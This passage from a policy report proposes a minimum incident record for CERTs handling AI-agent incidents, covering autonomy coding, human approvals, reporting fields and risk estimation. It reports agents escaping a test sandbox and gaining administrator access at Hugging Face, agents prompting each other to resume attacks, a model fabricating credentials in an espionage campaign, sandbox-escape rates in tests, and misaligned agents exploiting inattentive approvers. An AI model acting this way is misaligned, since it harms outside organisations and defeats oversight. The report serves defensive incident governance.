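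In the six-hour example, the human review came after Claude had downloaded the results. The person could still choose what to keep, but could no longer prevent the download. The operator should therefore note whether each decision came before or after the step it concerned, and only those that came before should count as decisions.

### What the critics disputed

Much of the argument about the campaign was over whether to call it autonomous. Anthropic described it as the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, saw "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions, closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. Mitrokotsa also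 found the 90% figure hard to accept. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks trivial but thought it significant that the AI had done most of the orchestration itself.

Some of the critics' best evidence came from Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein called the campaign the most autonomous misuse the company had seen but "not fully automatic or fully agentic". People had built the attack software, which was the hardest part, and a person had to review Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude began testing them. CyberScoop counted at least four human checks in Anthropic's diagram, which agrees with the published range. Klein's account is credible partly because it makes his company's discovery sound less dramatic.

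The hackers' timetable also suggests human involvement. They worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently did nothing on a Chinese public holiday. Software that needed no supervision would have had no reason to take these breaks. An affected organisation can often see such a pattern in its own logs, which makes it useful evidence when nobody knows who the operator is.

On these points the two sides agree about most of the facts, and a record listing the four to six decisions would have satisfied both. Other critics said that facts were missing. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, objected that outsiders still did not know how often humans had to intervene, where the model had made things up, or which tasks ordinary tools could have done as well. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no technical traces that defenders could search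 for. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Easterly's objection still applies to the public figures. The figure of "perhaps 4-6" comes from one company, and nobody has published the logs behind it, so a CERT should record it as the developer's estimate.

### Whether two analysts would agree

A field is of little use for statistics if the answer depends on who fills it in. Researchers test this by having two people code the same cases separately. They often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

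kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts sort 100 incidents into low and high autonomy. Each calls 80 of them high, and they agree on 90. They would agree on 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Its two authors coded 139 incidents for autonomy with very high agreement (a kappa of 0.95). However, they used only two bands, one for incidents where the user was present for each of the agent's contributions and one for incidents where the agent proceeded alone between points of user involvement. They had also developed the definitions together, after working through 200 incidents. Clerks in different countries, each with a page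 of guidance, would probably agree less often.

The bigger drawback is that the two bands distinguish little between events. The espionage campaign and the July intrusion would both be "high", although people repeatedly reviewed the first and nobody was reviewing the second. More levels would separate them but give analysts more to disagree about, and none of the studies here reports agreement for a five- or six-level scale.

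Other research suggests that coders agree most on what is visible from outside, and autonomy mostly is not visible. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two people coded 150 incidents involving children. They agreed acceptably on the type of harm but only moderately on how the system had failed, so the paper describes its findings on failures as provisional. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for who had provided an AI system and 0.66 to 0.84 for who had deployed it.

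Some analysts disagree even about whether a case belongs in the data. In *The CASE Framework* (2026), coders differed over whether an event showed multi-step autonomous behaviour. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, uses the flag "agency_debatable" to mark cases in which the agent's causal role is ambiguous. A CERT could easily add a similar flag, which would let analysts calculate totals with and without the doubtful cases.

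Written guidance helps reduce differences between annotators but does not eliminate them. The AI Incident Database used a harm taxonomy designed partly to reduce these differences, yet *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) still lists them among the main difficulties. Software may help more than it once did. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagging five security incidents had an average overlap of 0.71, while ChatGPT's overlap with them was only about 0.55. By 2026, an apparently automated coder in *Whose Risks Count?* reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human. Overlap and kappa are not directly comparable, and neither result concerns autonomy.

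Analysts should agree more often when they count an agent's decisions than when they choose an autonomy level, but nobody has shown this for agent incidents. A CERT could test it in a few days by giving two analysts the same 50 closed cases. Recording the count in ranges, such as none, 1 to 10, 11 to 100, and more than 100, would keep small differences in counting from affecting the classification. Analysts must be able to choose "undetermined" here too.

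### Approvals that nobody reads

Human oversight is hardest to classify when the user approves everything without looking. An agent whose user clicks "yes" 300 times in an afternoon is closely supervised on paper. Feng and colleagues warn about this "meaningless rubber stamping" and add that a misaligned agent might exploit an inattentive user to get risky actions approved.

Logs often show whether a person reviewed a request before approving it. The CERT can ask how long the request was on the screen, whether the person opened the relevant file or command, and whether they ever refused a request. Someone who approved a 2,000-line change within a second did not read it. The form should list all approvals on one line and those with some sign of review on another, and only the second group should count as human decisions. If the log records approvals without this detail, the number of human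 decisions is undetermined.

This rule could be unfair to people who supervise in other ways. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. It attributes this to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, though a higher rate of interruptions shows only that some users were watching some of the time. The field on who could have stopped the agent records this kind of supervision. It should include an engineer who had approved nothing but was following the run and had a working stop button.

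Operators will have reasons to slant these answers. A company facing a regulator may want to show many human approvals, while a suspect facing a prosecutor may prefer to say the agent acted alone. Investigators can settle both claims by checking the same log, which is another reason to ask for numbers rather than a description such as "human in the loop".

The espionage campaign is a difficult example because the published figures do not show how carefully the hackers checked the agent's work. Two minutes is a short time to review hours of work, so some approvals may have been cursory. But Claude had claimed to have credentials that did not work and had presented public information as secret, so the hackers had good reason to check.

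### Many agents acting together

Groups of agents distort all the counts. If 100 agents work unwatched for an hour, the time without review is one hour, but the agents have done 100 hours of work. The record should therefore give the elapsed time, the total number of actions and the number of agents. In the July intrusion, roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and took about 17,600 actions, an average of about 25 each. Without the number of agents, a reader could mistake that total for one very long run by a single agent.

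Only human decisions should count towards the autonomy level. This departs from the scale of Feng and colleagues, in which an agent's "user" can be another AI. Under their definition, an agent that needed a second agent's approval for every step would have little autonomy, even if no person had checked on either agent for a week. When one of OpenAI's agents resumed its attack because another had posted "GO", the number of human decisions stayed at zero. An automated monitor that can halt a run is still worth recording under who or what could have stopped the run.

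Supervision can also be uneven within a group. A person may approve the plan of a coordinating agent, which then divides the work among 20 others that nobody watches. That approval covers all of them if the plan described what they would do. If the plan gave only the general aim, the clerk should count decisions separately for the agents that took the harmful steps, since an average across the group would hide how closely those agents were supervised.

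For events involving several agents, the entry for designed autonomy should also record whether the agents were meant to communicate. In July, OpenAI's agents gained much of their independence through unplanned sharing of files, credentials and encouragement. An operator that examined each agent separately could have found it running as planned and missed what the agents were doing together.

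## A minimum record for agent incidents

About twenty questions cover an agent's origin, permission, stage and autonomy. That is too many to ask every company that reports a lost laptop or a failed update, and an affected organisation could answer only a few of them. A reporting scheme therefore has to decide where to put the questions and whom to ask before it settles their wording.

### A category, a module or a separate scheme

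A CERT could add "AI agent" to its list of incident types. It could instead keep its list and add a module of extra questions that opens only when an agent may have taken part. Or it could leave its form alone and let another authority run a separate scheme for AI incidents.

A new incident type for agents would take clerks almost no time to record, but it would spoil comparisons with earlier years. Suppose a CERT receives 1,000 reports of intrusions a year, and agents carried out 80 of them. If clerks must choose one type, those 80 move to the new category and intrusions appear to fall by 8%, even though the actual number is the same. If clerks can choose both, the two categories add up to 1,080 for 1,000 events. Either way, the new category would combine agents that criminals use as tools with agents that escaped from tests.

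Staff at a separate scheme could ask better questions, since they would understand the answers about training and safeguards. They could also record events such as Anthropic's visa applications, which a CERT has little reason to collect. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes one such scheme, a legal duty to report AI incidents that could threaten national security. But that scheme covers only events after deployment, so it would probably have missed the July intrusion, which happened in an internal test. Double counting is also likely. In July, Hugging Face would have reported to a CERT and OpenAI to the AI authority, and anyone who added the two totals would have counted one break-in twice.

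Setting up a new scheme also takes time. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices its designers face, including the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. An existing CERT has already made most of these choices.

For a CERT, the module is the best of these designs. The report form gets one new question, whether an AI agent took part, and answering "yes" or "suspected" opens the module. Everyone else answers only that extra question. The event keeps its ordinary type, so the CERT can still report, for example, 1,000 intrusions and add that 80 of them involved an agent. The question also needs an "unknown" option for cases where nobody has looked for an agent.

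*When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, discusses a similar choice for the OECD's own form. It suggests either adding security questions to the form or flagging security incidents and handling them in a parallel process. It divides incidents into accidental ones and intentional ones caused by an attacker. The July intrusion fits neither group, because it was an attack that no person intended. The module's first question should therefore be whether an agent was present, and questions about intent should come later.

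The module has two drawbacks. First, older records lack the new answer, so part of any early rise in agent incidents will come from clerks learning to recognise them. A CERT could estimate how much by rereading a sample of earlier reports. Second, a cyber form misses control incidents without a security breach. The CERT should let operators open the module without reporting a cyber incident, and should leave those cases out of its intrusion totals. In the EU, where the AI Office already receives reports from developers, the CERT and the AI Office could use the same case number to remove duplicates.

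### What existing proposals ask for

Several groups have drafted lists of questions, and the way each group worked explains most of the gaps.

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible questions for the OECD's list from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI incident monitor, its product recalls portal and its scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 they considered essential. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

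This method favours questions that somebody has already asked. None of the 29 covers whether a target's owner gave permission. One question covers the organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system, which has the same fault as a single "source" field. The options for how widely a system was deployed begin with a pilot project, so a model in a pre-release test can only be recorded as "other". However, Perset and colleagues expect countries to add questions, since they designed the framework to complement national schemes.

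*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) also starts from public databases. It adds severity, causes and further kinds of harm, for a total of 30 fields. It separates the developer from the deployer but has no field for permission, stage or autonomy. Its causes of failure, such as a misconfigured system or a missed maintenance warning, suit AI that helps run a power grid but do not describe an outside agent that breaks into one. An electricity or telecoms regulator could still use its list of affected systems, which distinguishes a control centre from a smart meter.

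Two other groups began with agents and asked for far more detail. Pustozerova and colleagues list 17 elements, including every message between agents, every use of a tool and the full chain of delegation. Two editors compiled the list, and the 23 experts they consulted did not necessarily endorse the parts outside their own specialities. The editors wrote the list for attacks on agents, though they think the description of the agent could also be used for attacks by agents. They leave open which elements should be mandatory. A report on the July intrusion with all 17 elements would have included more than 70,000 messages and files.

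Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, concentrate on causes and adapt a method that accident investigators use in aviation. They sort causes into three kinds:

- **System factors** come from how the developer trained and built the agent.
- **Contextual factors** come from its task, its tools and the information it received.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

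All three kinds of cause were present in the July incident. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent (system), many tasks were close to impossible and the sandbox did not fully contain the agents (context), and agents chose to look for the answers on another company's servers (cognitive). Each kind of cause needs a different fix, but an affected organisation can seldom identify any of them. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email. They could suggest causes of each kind from public information, but they would have needed the assistant's logs to establish why it had complied.

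Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to draft the most recent proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), for an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance. SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses and look for recurring failures, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), published on 4 August. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any case in which an AI system enters somebody else's system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. A mistaken belief that the target was simulated would not remove this duty.

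SAFE's trigger is well chosen because it requires no proof of harm or intent. However, government agencies could take part only as observers, so reporting an event to SAFE would not by itself put it in a CERT's records. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Their models carried out the Hugging Face, Medicare, visa and Gemini incidents.

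The proposals agree on much of what to record. Perset et al., Agarwal et al. and Ezell et al. all ask for the system's version as well as its name. Ezell et al., Pustozerova et al. and SAFE all call for operators to keep prompts, records of tool use and details of the agent's permissions.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the incident reporting forms of the OECD, the European Commission and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The OECD and CSET ask for detailed causes from the outset, while the Commission first asks what probably went wrong and leaves the root cause to the final report. The Commission's approach is better for agent incidents because the cause may still be unclear when the first report is made, as it was on 16 July, when Hugging Face could only have guessed at it.

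The lists also treat autonomy differently. Perset and colleagues ask for the system's maximum level of autonomy, with four options from "no-action" to "high-action". Pustozerova and colleagues ask separately for designed and effective autonomy, both of which a CERT needs.

### The proposed record

The table below keeps the OECD's fixed answers and the Commission's staged reporting, and adds the fields on permission and stage that the public databases lack. "First warning" means about 24 hours after discovery, and the final report comes about a month after the 72-hour report. Existing forms cover contact details, dates and techniques.

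| Field | Allowed answers | Who can answer | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent involved | Yes, suspected, no, unknown | Whoever reports | First warning |
| Reporter's role | Affected organisation, operator, developer, host, other | Whoever reports | First warning |
| Matching report | Received, awaited, not expected, unknown; shared case number | CERT | First warning |
| Systems reached | Each owner's name; real, simulated, unknown | Affected organisation, operator | First warning |
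| Owner's permission | Yes, no, undetermined | Affected organisation | First warning |
| Operator | Name or unknown, with confidence level | Operator, CERT | First warning |
| Agent still running | Yes, no, unknown; who can stop it | Operator, host | First warning |
| Logs preserved | Yes, partly, no, unknown; date of deletion | Anyone who holds logs | First warning |
| Developer, software builder, host | Names or unknown, with confidence levels | Operator, developer | 72 hours |
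| Model and version | Name, code or unknown, with confidence level | Operator, developer | 72 hours |
| Who set the task | Operator's staff, customer, another agent, outsider, unknown | Operator | 72 hours |
| Operator's permission | Yes, no, undetermined | Operator | 72 hours |
| Adversary's direction | Yes, no, undetermined | Operator, CERT | 72 hours |
| Stage of the run | Training, evaluation, internal use, limited release, general deployment, undetermined | Operator | 72 hours |
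| Outside access | Intended, left open by mistake, gained by getting past a control, none, undetermined | Operator | 72 hours |
| Safeguards | As in general release, reduced, none, undetermined | Operator, developer | 72 hours |
| Harm so far | None found, data exposed, data altered, service interrupted, money lost, people hurt, other, unknown | Affected organisation | 72 hours |
| Highest access gained | Public functions only, ordinary user, administrator, unknown | Affected organisation | 72 hours |
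| Number of agents | 1, 2 to 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000, more, unknown | Operator | Final report |
| Human oversight, planned and actual | Decisions: none, 1 to 10, 11 to 100, more, undetermined; longest time without review | Operator | Final report |
| Causes | System, context, agent's error, unknown | Operator, developer | Final report |
| Control incident | Yes, no, undetermined | CERT | Final report |

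An affected organisation fills in at most seven of the 22 fields: whether an agent took part, the organisation's own role, which systems the agent reached, whether the organisation had given permission, what logs it holds, the harm and the level of access. The operator fills in most of the others, and its deadlines should run from the day it learns of the event. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, so its 72-hour answers would have been due by 23 July.

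The CERT uses the answers on permission, the adversary and the operator's limits to decide whether the event was a control incident, so companies don't have to apply that definition to their own events. The agent's stated view of its target and the number of actions between human decisions can be optional in the final report.

Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark each date and number as known, estimated or unknown, and a CERT could adopt this practice unchanged. They also point out that "end date" on the Commission's form is ambiguous. For the July incident, it could mean 13 July, when the agents' activity at Hugging Face ended, or 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the evaluation. For agent incidents, the end date should be the day the last agent lost access to the affected system, with a separate entry for when the operator stopped the run.

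The record must stay open after the final report. If Hugging Face had sent a 72-hour report on 16 July, its final report would have been due on 16 August, ten days before OpenAI published its technical report.

### Severity and harm

Neither of the published severity scales works well for a break-in by an agent. The OECD's runs from "hazard" and "serious hazard" through "incident" and "serious incident" to "disaster", so it combines actual and potential harm. The July intrusion only arguably meets the OECD's definition of an incident, so it could rank as a hazard despite the agents' level of access. Agarwal and Nene's scale runs from "low" to "critical", and its examples all concern the extent of an outage. No service at Hugging Face stopped, so the intrusion would rank low or fall outside the scale.

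The record therefore has separate fields for harm and access. The July intrusion would be recorded as "data exposed" and "administrator", and the visa applications as "none found" and "public functions only". If criminals used an agent to shut down a hospital's records, the entries might be "service interrupted" and "administrator". A CERT could respond urgently when either entry is serious, without having to decide how much access equals how much harm.

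The written description should give the number of people affected and make clear who they are. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's form focuses on users of the AI system. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's research model, so a count of affected users would have been zero. Sidhu and colleagues' own template avoids this problem by counting users and non-users separately.

CSET would also record whether the harm can be repaired and how often it occurs. Few organisations could answer either question within 72 hours, so these details fit better in the final report.

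### What to preserve and what to submit

Investigators may need an agent's complete log, but a CERT does not need a copy of every log. Ezell and colleagues separate what a report should include from what developers should keep and hand over on request, and Pustozerova and colleagues make a similar distinction. The division below asks operators to submit somewhat less than Ezell and colleagues want, because their list is meant for investigators and this one is a minimum.

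| Material | Operator preserves | Operator submits |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Every prompt and later change | A short description of the task and its stated limits |
| Actions | The complete log, with times and results | The steps that reached other owners' systems |
| Written reasoning | All of it | Passages that bear on permission, if the CERT asks |
| Messages between agents | All of them | Those that led to a harmful step |
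| Credentials | Which ones the agent used and where it found them | Account names and issuers, never the passwords |
| Model and software | The exact version and settings | A name or permanent code |

The credentials row omits the authentication tokens themselves, which the experts' list includes, because a CERT that stored working tokens from hundreds of incidents would be an attractive target for attackers.

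An operator has to start preserving records at the first warning because companies delete logs on a schedule. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers can arrange for the company to keep nothing. A final report is due about 33 days after discovery, so an operator that deletes logs after 30 days could lose the evidence before it has to explain the event. Once anyone answers "yes" or "suspected", the operator should stop deleting records of that run and any related runs.

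Keeping logs longer would also help with incidents that nobody notices at first. EU law requires logs from some AI systems to be kept for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues think may be too short for a compromise that builds up slowly. Anthropic's experience supports their concern. It didn't discover its January break-in until August, when a company that kept logs for only six months could already have deleted the record.

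The operator should keep the logs where the agent cannot change them. In July, agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and could have altered any log stored on those machines. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder when he explained SAFE to Axios, but the comparison holds only if the agent cannot reach the recorder.

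When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead used an openly downloadable model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A CERT that plans to read submitted logs with AI should set up such a model in advance. It should also treat the logs as hostile text, since Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit agents that file or analyse reports.

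### The July intrusion on three dates

The next table shows the record a CERT could have filled in for the Hugging Face intrusion from the companies' public statements, assuming both companies had reported by the time they made those statements. It omits the reporter's role, whether the agents were still running and which logs existed, because the statements do not establish these for every date.

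| Field | 16 July | 21 July | After the report of 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent involved | Yes | No change | No change |
| Matching report | Awaited | Received | No change |
| Systems reached | Hugging Face (real) | No change | Adds a Modal customer, an account at another service, and OpenAI (all real) |
| Owner's permission | No | No change | No change |
| Operator | Unknown | OpenAI (probable) | OpenAI (confirmed) |
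| Developer | Unknown | OpenAI (probable) | OpenAI (confirmed) |
| Model and version | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release" model | Mainly an internal research model; also GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who set the task | Unknown | OpenAI's staff | Adds other agents |
| Operator's permission | Undetermined | No change | No |
| Adversary's direction | Undetermined | No change | No |
| Stage of the run | Undetermined | Evaluation | No change |
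| Outside access | Undetermined | Gained by getting past a control | No change |
| Safeguards | Undetermined | Reduced | No change |
| Harm so far | Data exposed; effect on customers unknown | No change | Data exposed, including five customer datasets |
| Highest access gained | Administrator | No change | No change |
| Number of agents | Unknown | No change | 101 to 1,000 at Hugging Face |
| Human oversight | Undetermined | No change | No decisions reported during the break-in |
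| Causes | Unknown | No change | System, context and agent's error |
| Control incident | Undetermined | No change | Yes |

Sixteen of the 19 entries changed at some point. The three that stayed the same were facts Hugging Face could establish from its own systems: that an agent had taken part, that Hugging Face had not permitted it, and how far the agent had got. This is a good reason to ask affected organisations for a few firm answers quickly and wait for the operator to supply the rest.

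On 16 July, the only clue to the operator's purpose was Hugging Face's view that the agents' software appeared to be built on a tool for security research. A clerk could have entered that under the software builder as "suspected". It would have been weak evidence of a test, because criminals use such tools too, but it might have prompted the CERT to ask developers whether they were running a test.

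OpenAI's statement of 21 July filled eight of the gaps by naming the models and explaining that the company had been testing them with reduced safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also described the models as acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". This suggests "no" for both operator permission and adversary involvement, but the CERT would have had only OpenAI's word, so both entries stay at "undetermined" and OpenAI is recorded only as the "probable" operator.

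Twelve entries changed between then and the end of August, some of them well before the technical report. *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (ThaiCERT, 2026) reports that by 31 July OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it first reported. Information about the causes came last. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the intrusion was as much an alignment failure (the models pursued something other than what their developer wanted) as a security failure. A form that accepted only one cause would have left out one of the two.

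*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the law should require better information sharing, citing the five days between the two companies' disclosures. The minimum record alone would not have closed that gap, because OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents were responsible. But if Hugging Face had found the OpenAI server address in its own records and reported it by 16 July, a CERT could have phoned OpenAI that day.

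### The burden on companies

Companies already complain that incident forms are too long, and this proposal makes them longer. Pustozerova and colleagues also worry that the administrative work could cause further failures during an incident response. Most organisations would see only the opening question. For those that report an agent, the web form could fill in two of the seven answers, on harm and access, because they usually repeat information the existing form requires.

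Operators have more to do than developers. A developer can take most of the 72-hour answers from the settings it used to start the run, but a small company that rents an agent may not know which safeguards its supplier had switched on. In that case, the company can enter "undetermined" and name the supplier. Busy clerks may enter "undetermined" everywhere, so the final report should require a reason for each remaining "undetermined", such as a deleted log or a supplier that did not reply.

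Filing the same facts with several authorities takes reporters more time than answering a few extra questions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a tool, FLARE-AI, that sends one report about a flaw in an AI system to several recipients. It is still a demonstration, and only a few organisations have agreed to receive its reports. A CERT, an AI regulator and an industry exchange such as SAFE could share incident reports in the same way if they used the same fields. Their deadlines are already close to one another, with SAFE's initial report to be requested within four business days.

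### Trade secrets and personal data

Developers will worry about revealing how their models work, but they do not have to submit training data, full prompts or the model's design for this record, and they can identify an unreleased model by a permanent code instead of its name. They would find CSET's request for detailed technical documents about the system harder to accept, and few CERTs would have the staff to read them.

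Pustozerova and colleagues describe a less obvious risk, that someone might attack a company just to force it to reveal secrets in its incident report. Publishing only totals may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose a CERT publishes a category once it contains five cases. A competitor that suspects a rival has had one incident could file four fake reports and see whether the category appears. Counting only cases that the CERT has checked against a second report or a log would make this much harder.

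Companies will report less if they expect their reports to leak. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, where such concerns contributed to under-reporting. They contrast it with EU aviation law, which combines mandatory and voluntary reports, requires authorities to remove identifying details and protects people who report from punishment. A legal duty to report can therefore coexist with protection for the reporter. However, AI developers might compete over the secrets in an incident report, which airlines rarely do with accident reports.

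The record needs almost no personal data, but the preserved logs may contain a lot. If an agent has copied a customer database, its operator holds that copy as evidence. The affected organisation will want it destroyed, while investigators will want it intact. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to block its own staff from accessing the copy, record what it contains, and delete it once the CERT and the affected organisation agree. Removing names from the logs only partly protects people's privacy, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can often recover identities from anonymised data.

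### Free text and rare combinations

Clerks can describe an unfamiliar event in free text, but they may also reveal a customer's name or a secret project. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains a fair number of reports. They warn that a rare combination of answers can identify a company even when the categories are fixed.

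Publishing rows from the proposed record could identify the organisations involved. The answers on permission, stage, outside access and safeguards alone allow 3,240 combinations (27 × 6 × 5 × 4). Many will never occur, but a CERT with 100 agent incidents a year would still have many combinations with only one case. A published row for an evaluation with reduced safeguards, in which hundreds of agents got past a control and reached another company's servers, would identify OpenAI to anyone who had seen the news coverage in July.

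A CERT should therefore publish totals for one or two fields at a time and withhold very small numbers. Researchers who need complete records could apply to use them under a confidentiality agreement. These limits will hide the rarest combinations of fields from the public, which may be the first examples of a new kind of failure. When such a case matters to others, the CERT can ask the companies involved for permission to describe it, or publish a warning that explains the failure without identifying them.

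Fixed categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a list of AI technologies drawn up before the transformer, the design behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Changing the categories often would prevent comparisons between years. The proposed categories should last longer than a list of technologies because they describe permission and circumstances, but some will still go out of date.

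The CERT therefore needs some free text, preferably in a short description that only its staff and the people handling the incident can read. Once a year, staff can review the cases marked "other" and create a new category when several resemble one another. If they keep each case's original category alongside the new one, analysts can still calculate totals under the earlier list.

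## Estimating and forecasting risk from incident records

A CERT that kept the minimum record for a year would know how many reports of each kind of agent incident it had received. It would not know how many incidents had happened, or whether agents had become more dangerous, because the number of reports depends on four things at once:

reported incidents = exposure × incident rate × share detected × share reported

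The number of reported incidents depends on exposure, the incident rate, the share of incidents that somebody notices, and the share of noticed incidents that somebody reports. Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which an incident could have occurred, such as the number of runs or hours. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and it is the only one of the four that describes how the agents behave.

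### What can raise the count

The table shows how changes in these factors affect the number of reports. All its figures are invented.

| Year | Runs | Incidents per 100,000 runs | Detected | Reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 million | 10 | 50% | 20% | 20 |
| A new law requires reports | 2 million | 10 | 50% | 80% | 80 |
| The definition now includes failed attempts | 2 million | 30 | 50% | 20% | 60 |
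| Operators run twice as many agents | 4 million | 10 | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| Safer agents, better monitoring and the new law | 2 million | 5 | 90% | 80% | 72 |

The new law quadruples the reports and the wider definition triples them, although the agents behave as before. In the last row, agents cause half as many incidents as at the start, but reports more than triple, so anyone who saw only the final column would mistake the safest year for one of the worst.

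A wide definition of an incident can greatly increase the total, as a press report from September 2026 shows. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total included failed and successful attempts, in both internal tests and real use. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

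Mills also explained that the number was so large because the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and at that volume even a small percentage of bad behaviour produces a big total. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. A million such runs would produce 15,000 "incidents" without any change in the model.

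These qualifications soon disappeared. In October, Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* mentioned "tens of thousands of incidents" without saying what the figure included. That figure and METR's total of 44 documented cases count different things, so a reader who compared them might wrongly conclude that the problem had grown a thousandfold.

The counting unit matters as much as the definition of an incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 actions in the AI Security Institute's tests, but the same events could count as ten runs or one incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims it had. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. A CERT can avoid the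 worst confusion by publishing separate counts of cases, affected organisations and agents.

Press attention can also raise or lower the totals. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the AI Incident Database receives more reports when the public is more interested in AI, but individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The effect of legal pressure is just as hard to predict, because legal demands bring old incidents to light but may also make companies more careful about what they write down. Dempsey describes how 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI in August to preserve its records, and how Alabama and California later issued subpoenas.

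### What a denominator adds

Self-driving cars in California are one of the few uses of AI with both a reliable count of incidents and a measure of exposure. Companies testing them must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage. The monthly counts from the two sources were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

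The researchers then used each source separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.06). News coverage of AI agents is unlikely to be a better guide, because a break-in on a server usually has no witnesses, unlike a crash on a public street.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the press-based count of incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that companies were driving more miles, not driving less safely. However, the fall could easily be chance, since a trend that strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the rate were constant. The comparison does show that nobody could have judged the cars' safety from the count alone.

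An incident report describes one event, so it cannot show exposure, meaning how much agents were used overall. Operators would have to report that separately, perhaps in a quarterly return giving the number of runs and agent-hours. The return should break these figures down by stage, outside access and safeguards, using the same categories as the incident record, because the numerator and denominator of a rate must cover the same activity.

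*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) suggests defining the question before counting events. Its template asks how many events of a certain kind occur in a given period, among a defined group with a defined exposure. For agents, the question could be "Among evaluation runs with reduced safeguards, in how many did an agent reach a real system without its owner's permission, per quarter?" Analysts then estimate the trends in harm and exposure separately, so they can tell whether the danger is growing or more people are using the product. If experts' plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100, the paper advises giving no estimate.

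Comparing incident totals from two periods removes some of the bias from under-reporting. If a CERT receives reports of a fifth of all incidents in both years, both totals will be too low, but the percentage change between them will be right. The comparison fails if a reporting law takes effect between the two periods, as the New York and Illinois laws do in January 2027. The CERT should then start a new series and not join it to the old one.

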